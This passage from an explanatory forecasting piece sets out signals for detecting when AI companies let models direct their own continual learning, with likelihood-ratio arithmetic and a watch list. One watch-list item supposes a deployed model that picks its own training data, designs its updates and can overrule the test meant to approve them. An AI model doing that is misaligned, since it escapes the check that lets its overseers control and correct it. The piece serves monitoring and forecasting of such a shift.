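| Official disclosures | A few months before to many months after (J) | AI-led work on the next model (E) | Vague wording or redaction (E) | Easy in a blog post, hard in audited records (J) |
| Forecasts and markets | Little of their own (J) | Criteria that don't require new weights (E) | Too few informed traders (J) | Easy where few people bet (J) |

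The early signals mostly show what is technically possible and give little indication of whether a company will use it. Product practices and outside tests appear closer to the shift to self-directed learning, but they don't establish who made the decisions. Disclosures could establish that, but they may come after the shift has happened. Two signals from different parts of the table are therefore more useful than many from one part.

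Companies can manipulate a signal without lying. If investors began to reward companies for "continual learning", marketing departments would apply the phrase to memory features, and the signal would become more common even though the shift was no more likely. In the worked example, if the chance of a false alarm rose from 15% to 40%, the ratio would fall from 4 to 1.5, and the same signal would raise a 10% estimate only to 14%.

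### A short watch list

Four observations deserve most of a forecaster's attention:

- An independent team shows that a large model can choose its own lessons through hundreds of updates, improve on varied work, and keep the skills it did not practise.
- A company that already updates live weights reports that the model now seeks out its own training material, designs its updates, or can overrule the test that approves them.
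- Outsiders find that a product has kept what it learned from use after they have cleared its notes and context, and rule out an ordinary new version.
- A reviewer with access to training records reports who or what chose the examples and accepted the updates.

A monthly check is about right. Someone who looked only every three months could have seen the Strawberry report after o1-preview was already out.

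The first two observations together should change a forecaster's estimate most while the outcome is still uncertain. A replicated result would weaken the objection that self-directed learning doesn't last, and a company's technical account would weaken the objection that nobody would risk it with customers. The two would also come from different people with different interests, so one mistake or exaggeration is less likely to explain both.

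Suppose the replicated result would appear 50% of the time if the shift were coming and 20% of the time if it were not, a ratio of 2.5. Suppose also that, once the result was public, the company's account would follow 40% of the time if the shift were coming and 4% of the time if it were not, a ratio of 10. Together, the two signals would raise a 10% estimate of the shift's probability to 74%. The individual figures are guesses, but the second ratio should be much larger than the first, because a company has few reasons to let a live model make such decisions unless it means to rely on them.

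The fourth observation would matter more than the other three because it could show directly that a deployed model was making the decisions, but by then it would confirm the change more than forecast it. The third is weaker alone than it looks, because a loop like Composer's could also produce it. It is most useful for checking the second, when a company says its model is learning and outsiders want to know whether its weights have changed.

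Forecasters should write down their ratios for each of these before the news arrives. The step-grading paper looked like an obvious warning after o1 came out, but in May 2023 it was one of many papers on getting language models to do mathematics.
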